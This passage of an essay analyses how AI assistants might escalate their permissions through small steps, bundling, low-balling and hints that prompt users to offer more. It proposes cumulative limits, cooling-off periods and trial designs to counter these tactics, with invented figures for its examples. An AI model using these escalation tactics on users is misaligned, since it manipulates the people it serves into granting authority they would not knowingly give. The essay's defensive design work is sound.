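A permission can also have several limits, and modest increases in each of them multiply. An assistant that may spend $20 per purchase, twice a week for four weeks, can spend $160 in total. A request to double all three numbers would raise the total eightfold, to $1,280. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes payment cards for AI agents whose authority ranges from a single transaction to a recurring budget, and points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit yet exceed its purchasing authority. A rule that checked only the amount per purchase would miss both a change from a single transaction to a recurring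 budget and a purchase the agent had no authority to make.

Bundling can also get people to agree to something they would refuse on its own. Imagine a user who values automatic rebooking of cancelled trains at $10 a month and would pay $6 a month to keep their purchase history private. If the assistant asked about each separately, the user would accept the rebooking and keep the history private. If it offered rebooking only in exchange for the purchase history, the user would still gain $4 a month by accepting, so a careful person would agree. They would be $6 a month worse off than with two separate questions, even though the assistant asked only once and told no lies.

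Users of coding agents often grant permissions broad enough to make later requests unnecessary. Anthropic found that nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had rules that approve commands in advance, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users wrote these rules by hand, presumably to stop the prompts, so a limit on how often the agent may ask would not have affected the rules.

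When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it also showed some users who had chosen a different setting a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. That prompt would pass the strictest limit on the number of requests, yet a single yes replaces most later requests. The switch may well be good for the user, but counting prompts doesn't show whether it is.

Combining requests is sometimes better. A plan for a whole task bundles several requests, but it shows the user their combined effect. It helps if the user can refuse each part, and the previous section's definition requires this before several choices count as one. In the spending example, the request should state the $1,280 as well as the three settings that produce it.

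### Hints that lead the user to offer

An assistant can sometimes get a higher spending limit without requesting one. After failing to buy concert tickets, it might report that they cost $24 and that its limit was $20. The user replies, "Fine, go up to $50." The user technically offered the increase, so a cap on the assistant's requests would not count this exchange.

An assistant that hid the reason for the failure would serve the user badly, but its explanation becomes a hint when it adds that a higher limit would have saved the evening, or mentions the limit each time it buys something. A hint may work partly because people don't recognise it as a request, which also puts it outside Cialdini and Goldstein's definition. Users may volunteer something that nobody asked for, like the women who pointed out the dropped parcel in the supermarket experiment.

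People may also find it harder to take back a yes they volunteered. Self-perception theory would predict this, because an offer seems to have no outside cause. No experiment described so far tests this with an AI assistant.

A user's offer of more freedom is a poor guide to whether the assistant has been hinting for it, because people also loosen their control of an agent as they come to trust it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. The rise may come partly from good results and partly from users tiring of approval prompts. To tell whether the assistant hinted, a reviewer has to read what it wrote before each offer.

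One workable rule is to count any unprompted remark that names a permission the assistant lacks and a benefit the user would get by granting it. The remark about the lost evening would count, but the bare report about the $24 ticket would not. The rule will sometimes count an innocent explanation, and the assistant then loses one request. Leaving hints out of the count would be worse for the user, since an assistant could hint after every purchase.

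### Do small steps get around any simple cap?

The arithmetic suggests that an assistant can get around any simple cap by taking small enough steps. Under the spending limit, it would eventually reach any amount, however few requests it is allowed in each period.

The claim depends on four assumptions. The assistant must be able to keep asking indefinitely. Each request for a higher limit must count as new, not as a repeat of an old one. The user must not take back what they have granted, so that the next request starts from there. Finally, the chance of a yes must not fall too far as the amount grows, which is the least certain of these assumptions.

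Suppose instead that people become more reluctant in proportion to the limit. They agree 95% of the time at $20, 47.5% of the time at $40 and 19% of the time at $100. A refusal still delays the assistant by only a week. Each step is a tenth of the current limit, so its size grows as fast as the chance of a yes shrinks, and the limit rises by an average of $1.90 a week. After a year the average limit is about $119 instead of $2,240, and after ten years it is about $1,000. This reluctance makes the average limit grow steadily instead of exponentially, but it doesn't stop the escalation. A user who never agrees to more than $200 does stop it, after the 24th yes, when the limit is $197.

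The claim fails if the assistant may ask about the spending limit only once and cannot change what the user agreed to. A 10% request then raises the limit to $22 and no further. The assistant would do better to request a larger amount, which the user can at least see in full. But this rule is so strict that it would also prevent an assistant from asking again when the user's needs change.

It also fails against people who notice the pattern. If a user checks the limit after every eight yeses and resets it to $20, it never rises above $43. But a weekly request for a little more is easy to overlook. The students in Dolinski's diary studies heard roughly 65 to 80 requests a week from other people. To notice the pattern, a user would have to connect this Monday's request with one made two months earlier.

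Milgram's obedience experiments show that people can go a long way up a series of small steps and then stop. *New Milgram replication in Poland* (Smith, 2017) describes a version in which 26 of 40 participants went on to the highest shock. That is the result one would expect if each participant had a 98.6% chance of continuing at each of the 30 switches. At that rate, 47% of users would grant all 52 weekly requests. But the participants did not drop out at a steady rate. In Milgram's 1963 account, nobody stopped before 300 volts, the twentieth switch, when the person supposedly receiving the shocks pounded on the wall. Participants seem to have stopped because something new happened, not because the next step was larger. An experimenter was also ordering them to go on, so these rates are weak evidence of how people would respond to an app.

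If a refusal ends the series, the claim fails for most users, since half of all users finish at $69 or less. This rule doesn't protect the 7% who never refuse, who may need protection most.

A cap that only counts requests does not limit how much an assistant can obtain, and an assistant could exploit this by increasing its requests in small steps if people keep agreeing. No experiment has followed anyone through a year of such requests, so the $2,840 figure is the amount the rule permits, not a forecast of what users would do.

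### The self-torturer

In the calculation, the user might say yes 52 times, which may sound foolish. *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), describes a case in which a careful and well-informed person seems to have good reason to say yes every time. The person agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may try out all the settings, and then the dial returns to its previous position. The wearer can stay there or move up by one, which pays $10,000, but may never move back down.

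The difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel, so each week the choice seems to be between gaining $10,000 and gaining nothing. But the highest settings are agony. Someone who took every step would have $10 million after about 19 years and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Quinn's device allows only one step a week, and this cap doesn't prevent that outcome.

The wearer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up the dial, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call circular preferences like these intransitive. They can cost people money even when no pain is involved. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer B to C, A to B, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades, Alex has the original computer and $3 less. An assistant that proposed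 one of these trades a week would stay well within most caps on how often it may ask.

Some philosophers reply that at least one step on the dial does the wearer more harm than good, even if the wearer can't tell which. If a thousand steps together do more harm than good, and the harms and benefits simply add up, then at least one step must do more harm than good. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, were among the first to argue that Quinn was wrong. As their critics report it, they imagine the wearer describing the pain at each setting many times. One setting might be called "moderately painful" on 3.7% of trials and the next on 4%. Nobody could feel that difference on a single trial, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more.

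Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the puzzle with the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet five grains are not a heap, so the rule must fail somewhere. "One more step is always worth it" fails in the same way. Elson illustrates this with a model in which each setting adds 5 units of benefit and increases the total pain by about a third. In this model, the tenth step is the last one worth taking, and from the sixteenth setting onwards the wearer would have been better off never starting.

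In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think a hidden bad step explains every case. They consider a smoker whose every cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is the same, so smoking doesn't stop being worth it at any particular cigarette. Many permissions are more like these cigarettes than like the dial. If each of 52 permissions carried a separate 1% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 41%, and the last permission would look no more dangerous than the first. The adding-up argument still implies that anyone who rejects the whole series was undervaluing the risk of each permission, on average.

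Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from goals with no exact point of success or failure, such as writing a good book or living without severe pain. No single moment's work is essential to the book, but someone who always finds something better to do will never write it. They argue that such a goal permits a person to pass up the better option at a given moment, and that a rational person does so often enough to achieve the goal. A user could therefore reasonably refuse a 10% increase without being able to explain what is wrong with that particular increase.

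Others recommend making a plan and keeping to it. Quinn thought the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and stop there. Michael Bratman adds that people should consider how they will later feel about changing a plan, and anyone who revises this one every week will end up regretting it. A total set in advance, which the next section considers, would be such a plan.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that anyone could choose the stopping point wisely. People can't learn from a few minutes at a setting what it is like to live with that pain, or with that much money. Budolfson advises going on until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping. The paper also discusses Chrisoula Andreou's proposal that people sort outcomes into broad categories and avoid ending up in a bad one when a good one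 was available. They wouldn't have to find the single best setting, but they would still have to recognise when they were in a good range.

Budolfson's advice works on the dial because the pain increases gradually, so the wearer goes only a little too far before noticing. A user who sets a spending limit may get no such warning. If the assistant buys sensibly for a year, the user has no sign that a limit of $2,840 is too high until the assistant makes one bad purchase for that amount. Unlike the self-torturer, who can never turn the dial down, the user can then lower the limit, but may not get the money back.

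## Adding limits on step, total and timing

A user can fix a total at the start, much as Quinn advised the self-torturer to fix a stopping point. The user then doesn't have to notice later that a spending limit has gradually risen. A developer can add such a total to a cap on requests, along with rules about step size, timing and wording. Each of these rules still allows some tactics, and a limit on step size may even help the asker.

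### A limit on the total

A cumulative limit caps the total the user can grant, however many requests the assistant makes. If the total is $200 a month, the assistant can spend only $200 a month even if the user approves 52 of the 10% increases in a row. Without the total, it could then make purchases of up to $2,840 each, and two of those a week would cost more than $22,000 in four weeks. The total has to cover a period, because a maximum per purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases.

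No experiment has tested such a limit on an assistant's requests, but the maximum follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how people react to small steps. The weakness is that an assistant that reaches $200 could ask to raise the total to $220 and continue the series, so only the user should be able to propose a higher total.

The user also has to choose a sensible limit before knowing how the assistant will behave. Many people will accept the developer's default. A review every six months showing what the assistant spent would give them more information than an empty box at sign-up.

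### Why privacy losses add up and permissions don't

Statisticians already use a cumulative limit of this kind. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing facts about a group without revealing much about any one member. Suppose two datasets, D₁ and D₂, differ only in one person's data. A method of analysis M meets the standard if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

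The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.105 (e^0.1) times as likely. After ten such analyses, the factor could be as large as 1.105 to the tenth power, or about 2.72, which is e¹. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so ten queries at 0.1 use up a budget of 1. NIST, the US standards agency, gives this example in a 2023 draft of what became *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

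Lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describe a program that enforces the budget by subtracting each query's loss from it and refusing to answer once too little remains. The guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A limit on requests needs the same property, because an assistant can choose its next request based on the last answer.

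The budget works because every query uses up an amount measured in the same unit, and the program can calculate the worst case before it answers. Permissions have no such unit, so access to a calendar can't be measured against access to a mailbox. Some permissions are also more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can read email and open websites can reset the user's passwords, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. Others overlap; for example, access to one folder adds nothing if the agent can already read the whole disk.

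Separate totals in ordinary units, such as dollars a month or the number of people the assistant may write to, seem more honest than a points system. A developer could assign points to each kind of access, perhaps one for a calendar and five for a mailbox, but then the company that wants the access would decide how much each kind counts. Where there is nothing to count, the user needs a list of what the assistant may use, with dangerous combinations as separate entries.

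Even with a common unit, it is unclear how large a budget should be. The NIST draft describes an ε of 1 or less as giving strong protection in most cases, notes that many real systems use values up to 20, and calls the choice of ε an open question.

Privacy researchers have also found that separate budgets for each asker can fail. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a planned web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their advertisements lead to sales, and gives each advertiser its own budget in the user's browser. The paper proves that an advertiser can learn more than its budget allows, by an amount that grows with the number of advertisers, even if none of them collude. This is because one advertiser's results can affect which advertisements people see next, and so affect the data that another collects.

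A single budget for all advertisers avoids this, but an attacker could register many websites and use it up. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore added quotas for individual sites and limited how many sites could draw on the budget after each genuine action by the user. The draft standard now includes their design. A company with several agents similarly needs one total for all of them, since one agent's request can make the user more likely to agree to another's. It may also need a quota for each agent, so that a shopping agent can't use the whole allowance before a travel-booking agent needs it.

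### Large steps and small ones

A limit on step size might bar any request for more than 10% above what the user has already granted. This would rule out a jump like the one between the two signs in Palo Alto, as well as the very large opening request that door-in-the-face requires.

A maximum step still permits the small increases that people accepted most readily in the experiment on cancer donations, so it could push an assistant towards the size that users are most likely to approve. It also creates more requests, since a user who wanted to raise a $20 limit to $200 would have to approve 25 increases.

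A minimum step might protect people better. If every request had to double the limit, the assistant would pass $1,000 after six approvals instead of the 42 needed with 10% increases, but each request would be hard to overlook. If a refusal ends the series and users accept each 10% increase 95% of the time, about 12% of them would reach $1,000. Doubling would bring fewer people that far if they accepted each request less than about 70% of the time. Nobody has measured that rate for spending limits. Doubling would also require someone who needs $24 for a concert ticket to allow $40. A developer who has set a firm total probably doesn't need a rule on step size.

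### Waiting after a no

A cooling-off period could require the assistant to wait before asking again. Experiments on delay suggest this would weaken door-in-the-face but not foot-in-the-door, so the wait should apply only after a refusal. It fails if the assistant can avoid the wait by presenting the smaller follow-up request as a new subject.

### Waiting after a yes

The other kind of cooling-off period gives people time to reconsider something they have agreed to. American law has long used it against high-pressure selling. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule from the 1970s, customers have three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Lawmakers expected people to recover from the sales talk and back out of bad deals.

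Few customers cancel during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of those that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among these 155, 35% said that customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. The paper also describes two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981. One questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found nobody who had used the FTC's cooling-off rule to cancel. In the other, company executives estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

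The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% of buyers were very satisfied. Sellers may also offer better deals because customers can cancel, as Sovern acknowledged in an interview with Marketplace (2024). Only about one business in nine answered the questions in the later survey, and those that did may treat their customers better than the rest.

Still, inertia is a plausible part of the explanation. People tend to value what they already own, stay with existing arrangements and defend choices they have made. They may also learn nothing new before the three days are over. In 1981, 82% of buyers received their goods after that. Similarly, a user who shares a mailbox on Monday will often have no sign by Thursday of whether it was a mistake.

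Reminding customers aloud that they can cancel seems to make them a little more likely to do so. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. An assistant could also tell users how to withdraw a permission, though it should do so after they have decided, because a promise that they can always change their mind may make them say yes. Paul Harrison of Deakin University told The New Daily (*‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’*, 2016) that sellers deliberately use the right to cancel to get a signature. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers who answered the question thought that the right made customers more willing to buy.

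A stronger rule would make the agreement lapse unless the person confirms it. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, included this rule in a model law in 1970. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2012) also proposes that the law presume withdrawal instead of consent. It relates the weakness of cooling-off periods to reciprocation and consistency, two of the processes psychologists use to explain sequences of requests.

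But requiring confirmation can block too much. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* reports an online test in which none of the 759 consumers used a right to cancel. According to *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), a summary by Consumer Action Law Centre, which commissioned the research, nobody confirmed a choice on their own initiative either. When the researchers contacted people and asked, 30% switched to the alternative. Harrison wants a sale to lapse unless the buyer contacts the seller 24 to 48 hours later, with no contact from the seller in between. If real buyers behaved like the people in this test, that rule would end almost every sale, including the ones people wanted, though real buyers would presumably make more effort for something they cared about.

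In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced new rules for selling GAP insurance, which covers part of the loss when a car is stolen or written off. Car dealers, who usually sell it along with the car, had to give customers specified information and wait two clear days before completing the sale, though a customer could choose to complete it a day after the dealer introduced the product. In *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018) compared dealers' GAP sales with those of a product that had previously followed the same trend. They estimated that dealers' sales were 16% to 23% lower than they would have been without the new rules.

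Some of the effect may have come from the information rather than the pause, because the evaluation could not separate the two. Of the people who bought from a dealer, 63% believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer introduced it, so either some dealers ignored the rule or many buyers misremembered. Brauner and colleagues could not tell how many of the people who no longer bought would have been glad of the insurance, but the regulator had reason to think there were few, because insurers had been paying out only £10 in claims for every £100 of premiums.

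An assistant could follow a similar procedure for lasting permissions. The user says yes on Monday, and on Tuesday a plain screen asks whether to keep or drop the permission, which lapses if the user doesn't answer. This should catch some hasty decisions. It probably won't do much about the foot-in-the-door effect, which lasts through longer delays. A tired user may also click through the second screen as quickly as the first.

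### Saying where the requests lead

To prevent foot-in-the-door and low-balling, a rule could require an assistant that plans several requests to name the final one at the start. For example, before asking to see a calendar, it would say that it intends to ask to see email later. In the low-ball experiments, people who heard the full terms at the start agreed much less often than those who learned the worse terms after saying yes, so stating the terms early seems to remove most of that pressure. The foot-in-the-door experiments did not test what happens if the asker announces the larger request first.

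An announcement could make the small request look modest by comparison. But in the 1975 zoo experiment, hearing about both jobs together raised agreement only slightly, perhaps by chance. Agreement rose much more when people were asked to do the large job first and refused.

The rule also misses sequences that nobody planned, such as an effective order of requests that may emerge when a company tunes its assistant on approvals. The developer can look for such patterns in its records. If most users who share a calendar are asked for their email within a month, the calendar request should mention that.

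### Asking for the whole amount again

At hearings on the FTC's cooling-off rule, a Chicago newspaper editor said any housewife would refuse to spend $450 on pots and pans, but that salesmen turned the price into "a few dollars a week". An assistant does much the same when it asks to raise a $100 limit by $10. It should instead ask for the full $110 and state that the user originally allowed $20.

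This addresses the series of small increases by changing what the user compares. The evidence is indirect. Claude Code's users reject whole plans much more often than single commands, though perhaps for other reasons. The proposal also relies on Burger and Caputo's untested idea that people compare a revised price with the one they already accepted.

Showing the whole amount may not be enough, because a user who refuses the $110 still has a limit of $100. A stronger version makes the old permission expire every few months, returning the limit to $20 unless the user renews it. People may renew out of habit, so the renewal screen should show how the assistant has used the permission. Someone whose largest purchase was $31 has a good reason to choose a limit well below $100.

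### Cancelling a yes when the terms change

A rule against low-balling could cancel the user's earlier yes whenever the terms get worse. This changes little if the assistant can ask again immediately, because the low-ball already includes a second chance to say no, and many students in the 7 a.m. experiment didn't take it.

Changing who asks might help more, since the low-ball lost its advantage in Burger and Petty's small experiment when a different researcher presented the worse terms. A developer could apply this by having the assistant cancel the purchase and the payment screen present the new price. It is unknown whether users would see that screen as a different asker.

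The rule could also produce many trivial questions, since a fare increase of one dollar would cancel the approval. A user can avoid this by approving a maximum price in advance. If the user approves a fare of up to $220, the assistant doesn't need to ask again when the price rises from $200 to $210. The assistant must still look for the cheapest suitable ticket, or the user will usually end up paying the maximum.

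### Letting one refusal end the series

The counting definition already bars repeats of what the user refused. Under a broader rule, one refusal would block every request for more of the same kind. If the user refused a $110 limit, then for at least 12 months the assistant could not ask for $105, for a larger number of purchases or for permission to renew subscriptions.

This counters persistence and the door-in-the-face technique, and the experiments on delay support it. It also stops most escalating sequences, as in the spending example, but it doesn't help users who never refuse, so the assistant also needs a limit on the total.

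If a refusal bars the company from asking again for a year, designers will also want to avoid hearing a no. They may have the assistant hint until the user seems willing, or wait to ask until the user is tired or pleased. Counting hints as requests makes hinting less useful, but to detect strategic timing a reviewer would have to look at when the assistant asks.

### What the limits cost

These rules will block some requests that users would have welcomed. A person who refuses a higher spending limit during a busy week may want it a month later but never think to change the setting. Stricter limits also give an assistant a reason to ask for more at once. A limit on the total curbs this for money, but an assistant can still ask for mail, contacts and location in a single request unless the user can refuse each separately.

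An assistant that can't ask for approval may also act without it, because it has a task to finish and an earlier approval may seem to cover the next step. Anthropic's classifier made this kind of mistake when it treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one. The assistant therefore has to stop when it reaches a limit, so users will sometimes come back to unfinished work.

All these limits require a record of what the user granted, refused and later changed. That record can reveal private information, such as a refusal to share messages from a clinic. In the advertising standard, the browser keeps its budgets on the user's device, and an assistant could keep its record there too. It needs to store only the type of permission, the answer and the date, and can delete a refusal when it expires.

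Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) lists further drawbacks, including delay, the burden of compliance and moral hazard, where people take less care because a rule protects them. More than four fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing, which is to be expected when hardly anyone uses it. The British insurance rule made bigger changes and was more expensive. Firms paid £5 million to £8 million to introduce it and about £1 million a year afterwards, while the regulator put the benefit to consumers at £26 million to £28 million a year.

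### A combined rule

The following rule adds to the daily cap and the counting definition. It leaves out a limit on step size.

1. The user sets a total for each thing that can be measured, such as dollars a month, and a list of permissions for everything else. All of a company's agents share these limits, and none of them may ask to raise a total.
2. Each request states everything the assistant could do after a yes, what the user allowed at the start, and any larger request that is likely to follow.
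3. A lasting permission takes effect the next day if the user confirms it, and expires after six months unless the user renews it. Approval for a single step in a task the user set takes effect immediately and counts towards the total.
4. If the terms get worse, the earlier yes no longer counts. A separate screen presents the new terms, unless they fall within a maximum the user has already approved.
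5. A no ends requests for more of the same kind for 12 months. The user can reopen the subject at any time.
6. An assistant that reaches a limit stops and reports what it has left undone.

The wait after a refusal has the best experimental support, but the experiments showed only that a delay of days or a week removes the advantage of door-in-the-face, so the choice of 12 months is a judgement. Next-day confirmation has some support from the British insurance sales, where customers also received new information. The separate screen for changed terms is based on one small experiment with human askers. The low-ball comparisons support stating the terms early.

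Limiting the total guarantees a maximum by arithmetic, but doesn't ensure that the user chose a good one. The case for announcing later requests, restating the whole amount, making permissions expire and stopping at a limit rests on reasoning. The announcement seems the most likely of these to backfire, so a developer should be readiest to drop it if users who see it agree to more than users who don't.

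## Measuring whether the limit reduces pressure

To find out whether a rule helps or backfires, a developer has to compare users who have it with similar users who don't. If 54% of an assistant's users share their mailbox, the cause could be pressure, a useful feature or both. The figure means little until the developer knows how many would have agreed if the assistant had simply asked.

### The outright comparison, with numbers

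Suppose a developer tests two ways for an assistant to request access to users' mailboxes. The figures here are invented. The developer randomly divides 5,000 users into two equal groups. The assistant asks one group directly, and 1,150 of the 2,500 (46%) agree. It asks the other group for access to their calendars first, and requests the mailbox only if the user grants that. In this group, 2,000 people share their calendars and 1,350 of them then share their mailboxes.

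Of the 2,500 people in the sequence group, 1,350 (54%) agreed, compared with 46% of those asked outright. The sequence therefore raised agreement by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 11. Counting only the 2,000 people who shared the calendar would give 67.5% and an apparent gain of 21.5 points, but most of that gain would come from ignoring the 500 people who refused to share it.

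The same problem arises in real data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared people who were asked to approve every action of a simulated agent with people who set standing rules first. When the agent tried to go beyond its task, people with standing rules approved 66.8% of the prompts they saw, against 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. But people with standing rules saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask". If we include the actions that their other rules allowed or blocked, 60.4% of the agent's attempts to go beyond its task went ahead, and the gap shrinks from about 27 percentage points to 20.

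Comparing a sequence of requests with a single direct request measures only the pressure that the sequence adds, and a direct request can also be hard to refuse. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of cookie banners on 3,947 people in France. Although 31% said they were not comfortable sharing their data online in any way, only 17% refused or customised cookies on a neutral banner.

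The target request also has to be one that a fair number of people refuse. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so no sequence of requests could raise that rate by more than three percentage points.

### A trial with four groups

To test a limit, the developer needs four groups with the same target request. One group hears it directly. The others go through the sequence with no limit, with a cap on the number of requests, or with the combined rule from the previous section. Suppose each group has 2,500 people, and 46% agree when asked directly, 54% with no limit, 53% with the cap and 48% with the combined rule.

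| Comparison | Difference (invented) | 95% confidence interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit minus direct request | 8 points | 5 to 11 | How much the sequence raises agreement |
| No limit minus count cap | 1 point | −2 to 4 | How much of that the cap removes |
| Count cap minus combined rule | 5 points | 2 to 8 | How much more the other rules remove |
| Combined rule minus direct request | 2 points | −1 to 5 | How much remains under all the rules |

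In this example the cap removes little of the added agreement, and the other rules remove most of it. If the first difference had been close to zero, the trial could not have tested the limits, because there would have been no added agreement to remove. The third comparison doesn't show which of the other rules helped. A larger trial could add groups that each omit one rule, starting with the announcement of later requests.

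The analysis must also include people who switch the assistant off or cancel their account. If constant requests drive away the users who find them most annoying, the agreement rate among the rest will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. Company records should show whether someone who left had granted the permission, and anyone who had not is counted as not agreeing. The study of standing rules analysed only complete submissions, so it cannot show whether one design made more people give up. It also assigned its later recruits to a single group instead of randomising them, though it reports the results for the randomised participants separately.

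A limit can also lower agreement by preventing the assistant from ever making the target request. To separate this from reduced pressure, the developer could end the trial by showing every group the same plain screen, with equally prominent buttons for sharing the mailbox and keeping it private. Bielova and colleagues similarly showed all their participants a neutral banner on a third website. Of those who had already seen two banners that hid the option to decline behind another link, 10% refused or customised cookies, compared with 19% of those who had seen only neutral banners. A final screen can therefore show whether earlier requests still affect people's choices, but not what they would have chosen without those requests.

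### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of people who agree. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, which is called its power.

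| Shares to tell apart | Example | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 32.6% and 53.7% | The average low-ball result | About 83 |
| 46% and 54% | A correlation of .08 | About 610 |
| 50% and 54% | A limit that halves an 8-point effect | About 2,445 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A trial large enough to detect the effect of a sequence may therefore be much too small to detect the benefit of a limit.

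The classic experiments often had between 20 and 40 people in a group. Each request took a telephone call or a visit, so large groups were expensive. In the soap experiment, 8 of 36 women agreed to a direct request. For the difference to be statistically significant, at least 16 of the 36 in another group had to agree, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the true gain was 9 points, an experiment of that size could miss it, and a significant result would make it look more than twice as large.

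Testing several comparisons at once increases the chance of a false alarm, so a trial with many groups needs more people. Bielova and colleagues accounted for this when they calculated that 4,000 people in six groups would let them detect a rise of about 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 14%.

A non-significant difference is not enough to show that a limit has removed the pressure. The developer should decide in advance how much added agreement is tolerable, perhaps three points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies below that. The combined rule in the invented trial would fail this test because its interval reaches almost five points.

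### Outcomes beyond the yes

For software permissions, a developer must look beyond the click for signs of follow-through, such as whether people use the feature the permission was for. Someone who shares a mailbox to get flight reminders but never turns them on has gained little from agreeing. For a paid plan, the developer can count payments.

Withdrawals are easy to record, but a low count can be misleading because few people cancel anything without a reminder. After a month, the developer could show users what they granted and ask whether they want to keep it.

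Measured regret also depends on whether people are reminded of what they accepted. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2020) had 150 students in Austria and Germany use an imitation flight-search website. One version of its cookie dialogue had a highlighted button that accepted all three uses of cookies, whichever boxes the student had ticked. Students then tried to recall their choice and rated their regret from 1 to 5. They rated it again after learning what they had accepted.

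| | With the highlighted button | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all three uses | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| Correctly recalled their choice | 73.5% | 90.0% |
| Regret before the reminder | 2.30 | 2.23 |
| Regret after the reminder | 2.69 | 2.39 |

Before the reminder, regret was almost the same in both groups, so a survey that left out the reminder would have missed any difference. Machuletz and Böhme attribute the later rise to the button, because regret rose significantly only in the group that saw it. But the two rises differ by only 0.23 points, and a confidence interval calculated from their statistics runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. The evidence on recall is stronger, since only 55.6% of the students who clicked the highlighted button in this version could say correctly what they had accepted.

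Bielova and colleagues reminded people of their choice and asked whether they were satisfied with it. With the neutral banner, 54% were satisfied, compared with 44% when the option to decline was hidden behind another link. Asking about the banner itself was less revealing. Hiding the option cut refusals and customised choices from 17% to 4%, yet 72% still said they would like to see more banners like that one, compared with 78% for the neutral banner.

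Regret also has to be calculated as a share of everyone in each group, because the people who agree after a sequence differ from those who agree when asked directly. In the invented trial, suppose 10% of the people who agreed to the direct request regret it, and 15% of those who agreed after the unlimited sequence do. Regretted agreements then make up 4.6% of the first group and 8.1% of the second. The sequence adds 3.5 percentage points of regretted agreement and 4.5 points of agreement that people don't regret.

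A developer can also ask people how pressured they felt. In *Forms of Commitment*, Sommers and Bohns (2026) asked people to let researchers search their smartphones, and those asked in writing felt more pressured than those asked aloud. But reported feelings don't always match behaviour. In the study of standing rules, participants in every group reported similarly high control, even though some groups let the agent overreach much more often than others.

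Surveys about regret and recall are useful only if enough people answer. Machuletz and Böhme got more than 88% of their participants to finish by running the study in classrooms. They mention a field experiment on cookie banners in which 110 of the more than 30,000 visitors invited to a survey completed it. People with strong feelings about privacy may be especially likely or unlikely to reply.

### When more agreement reflects trust

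People may agree to more because experience has given them good reason to. If a user decides to share a mailbox because three weeks of calendar reminders have been accurate, that decision is sensible. A limit that prevented it would still count as a success in the outright comparison.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, while their interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. People who had just stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. However, someone who no longer approves each step can stop the agent only by interrupting it, and users who disliked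 the agent probably left long before their 750th session.

Approvals would rise over time under either explanation. In the same survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests, which could be a reasonable response to a reliable tool or a sign of fatigue.

A trial can separate the effect of having already said yes from the effect of good experience by controlling what people have experienced. The direct group should hear the target request after the same number of weeks as the other groups, so that everyone knows the assistant equally well. The developer could add a group that agrees to share the calendar but whose access starts only after the mailbox request. If these users, who have said yes but seen no results, share the mailbox more often than the direct group does, good experience with the calendar can't be the reason. The soap experiment had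 a similar group, the women who promised to answer questions that the caller never asked, but it was too small to settle the matter.

Other observations can also help.

| Observation | What trust predicts | What pressure or habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes a visible mistake | Users become less willing to agree | Agreement hardly changes |
| A test includes a clearly harmful request | Users refuse it | Users approve it with the rest |
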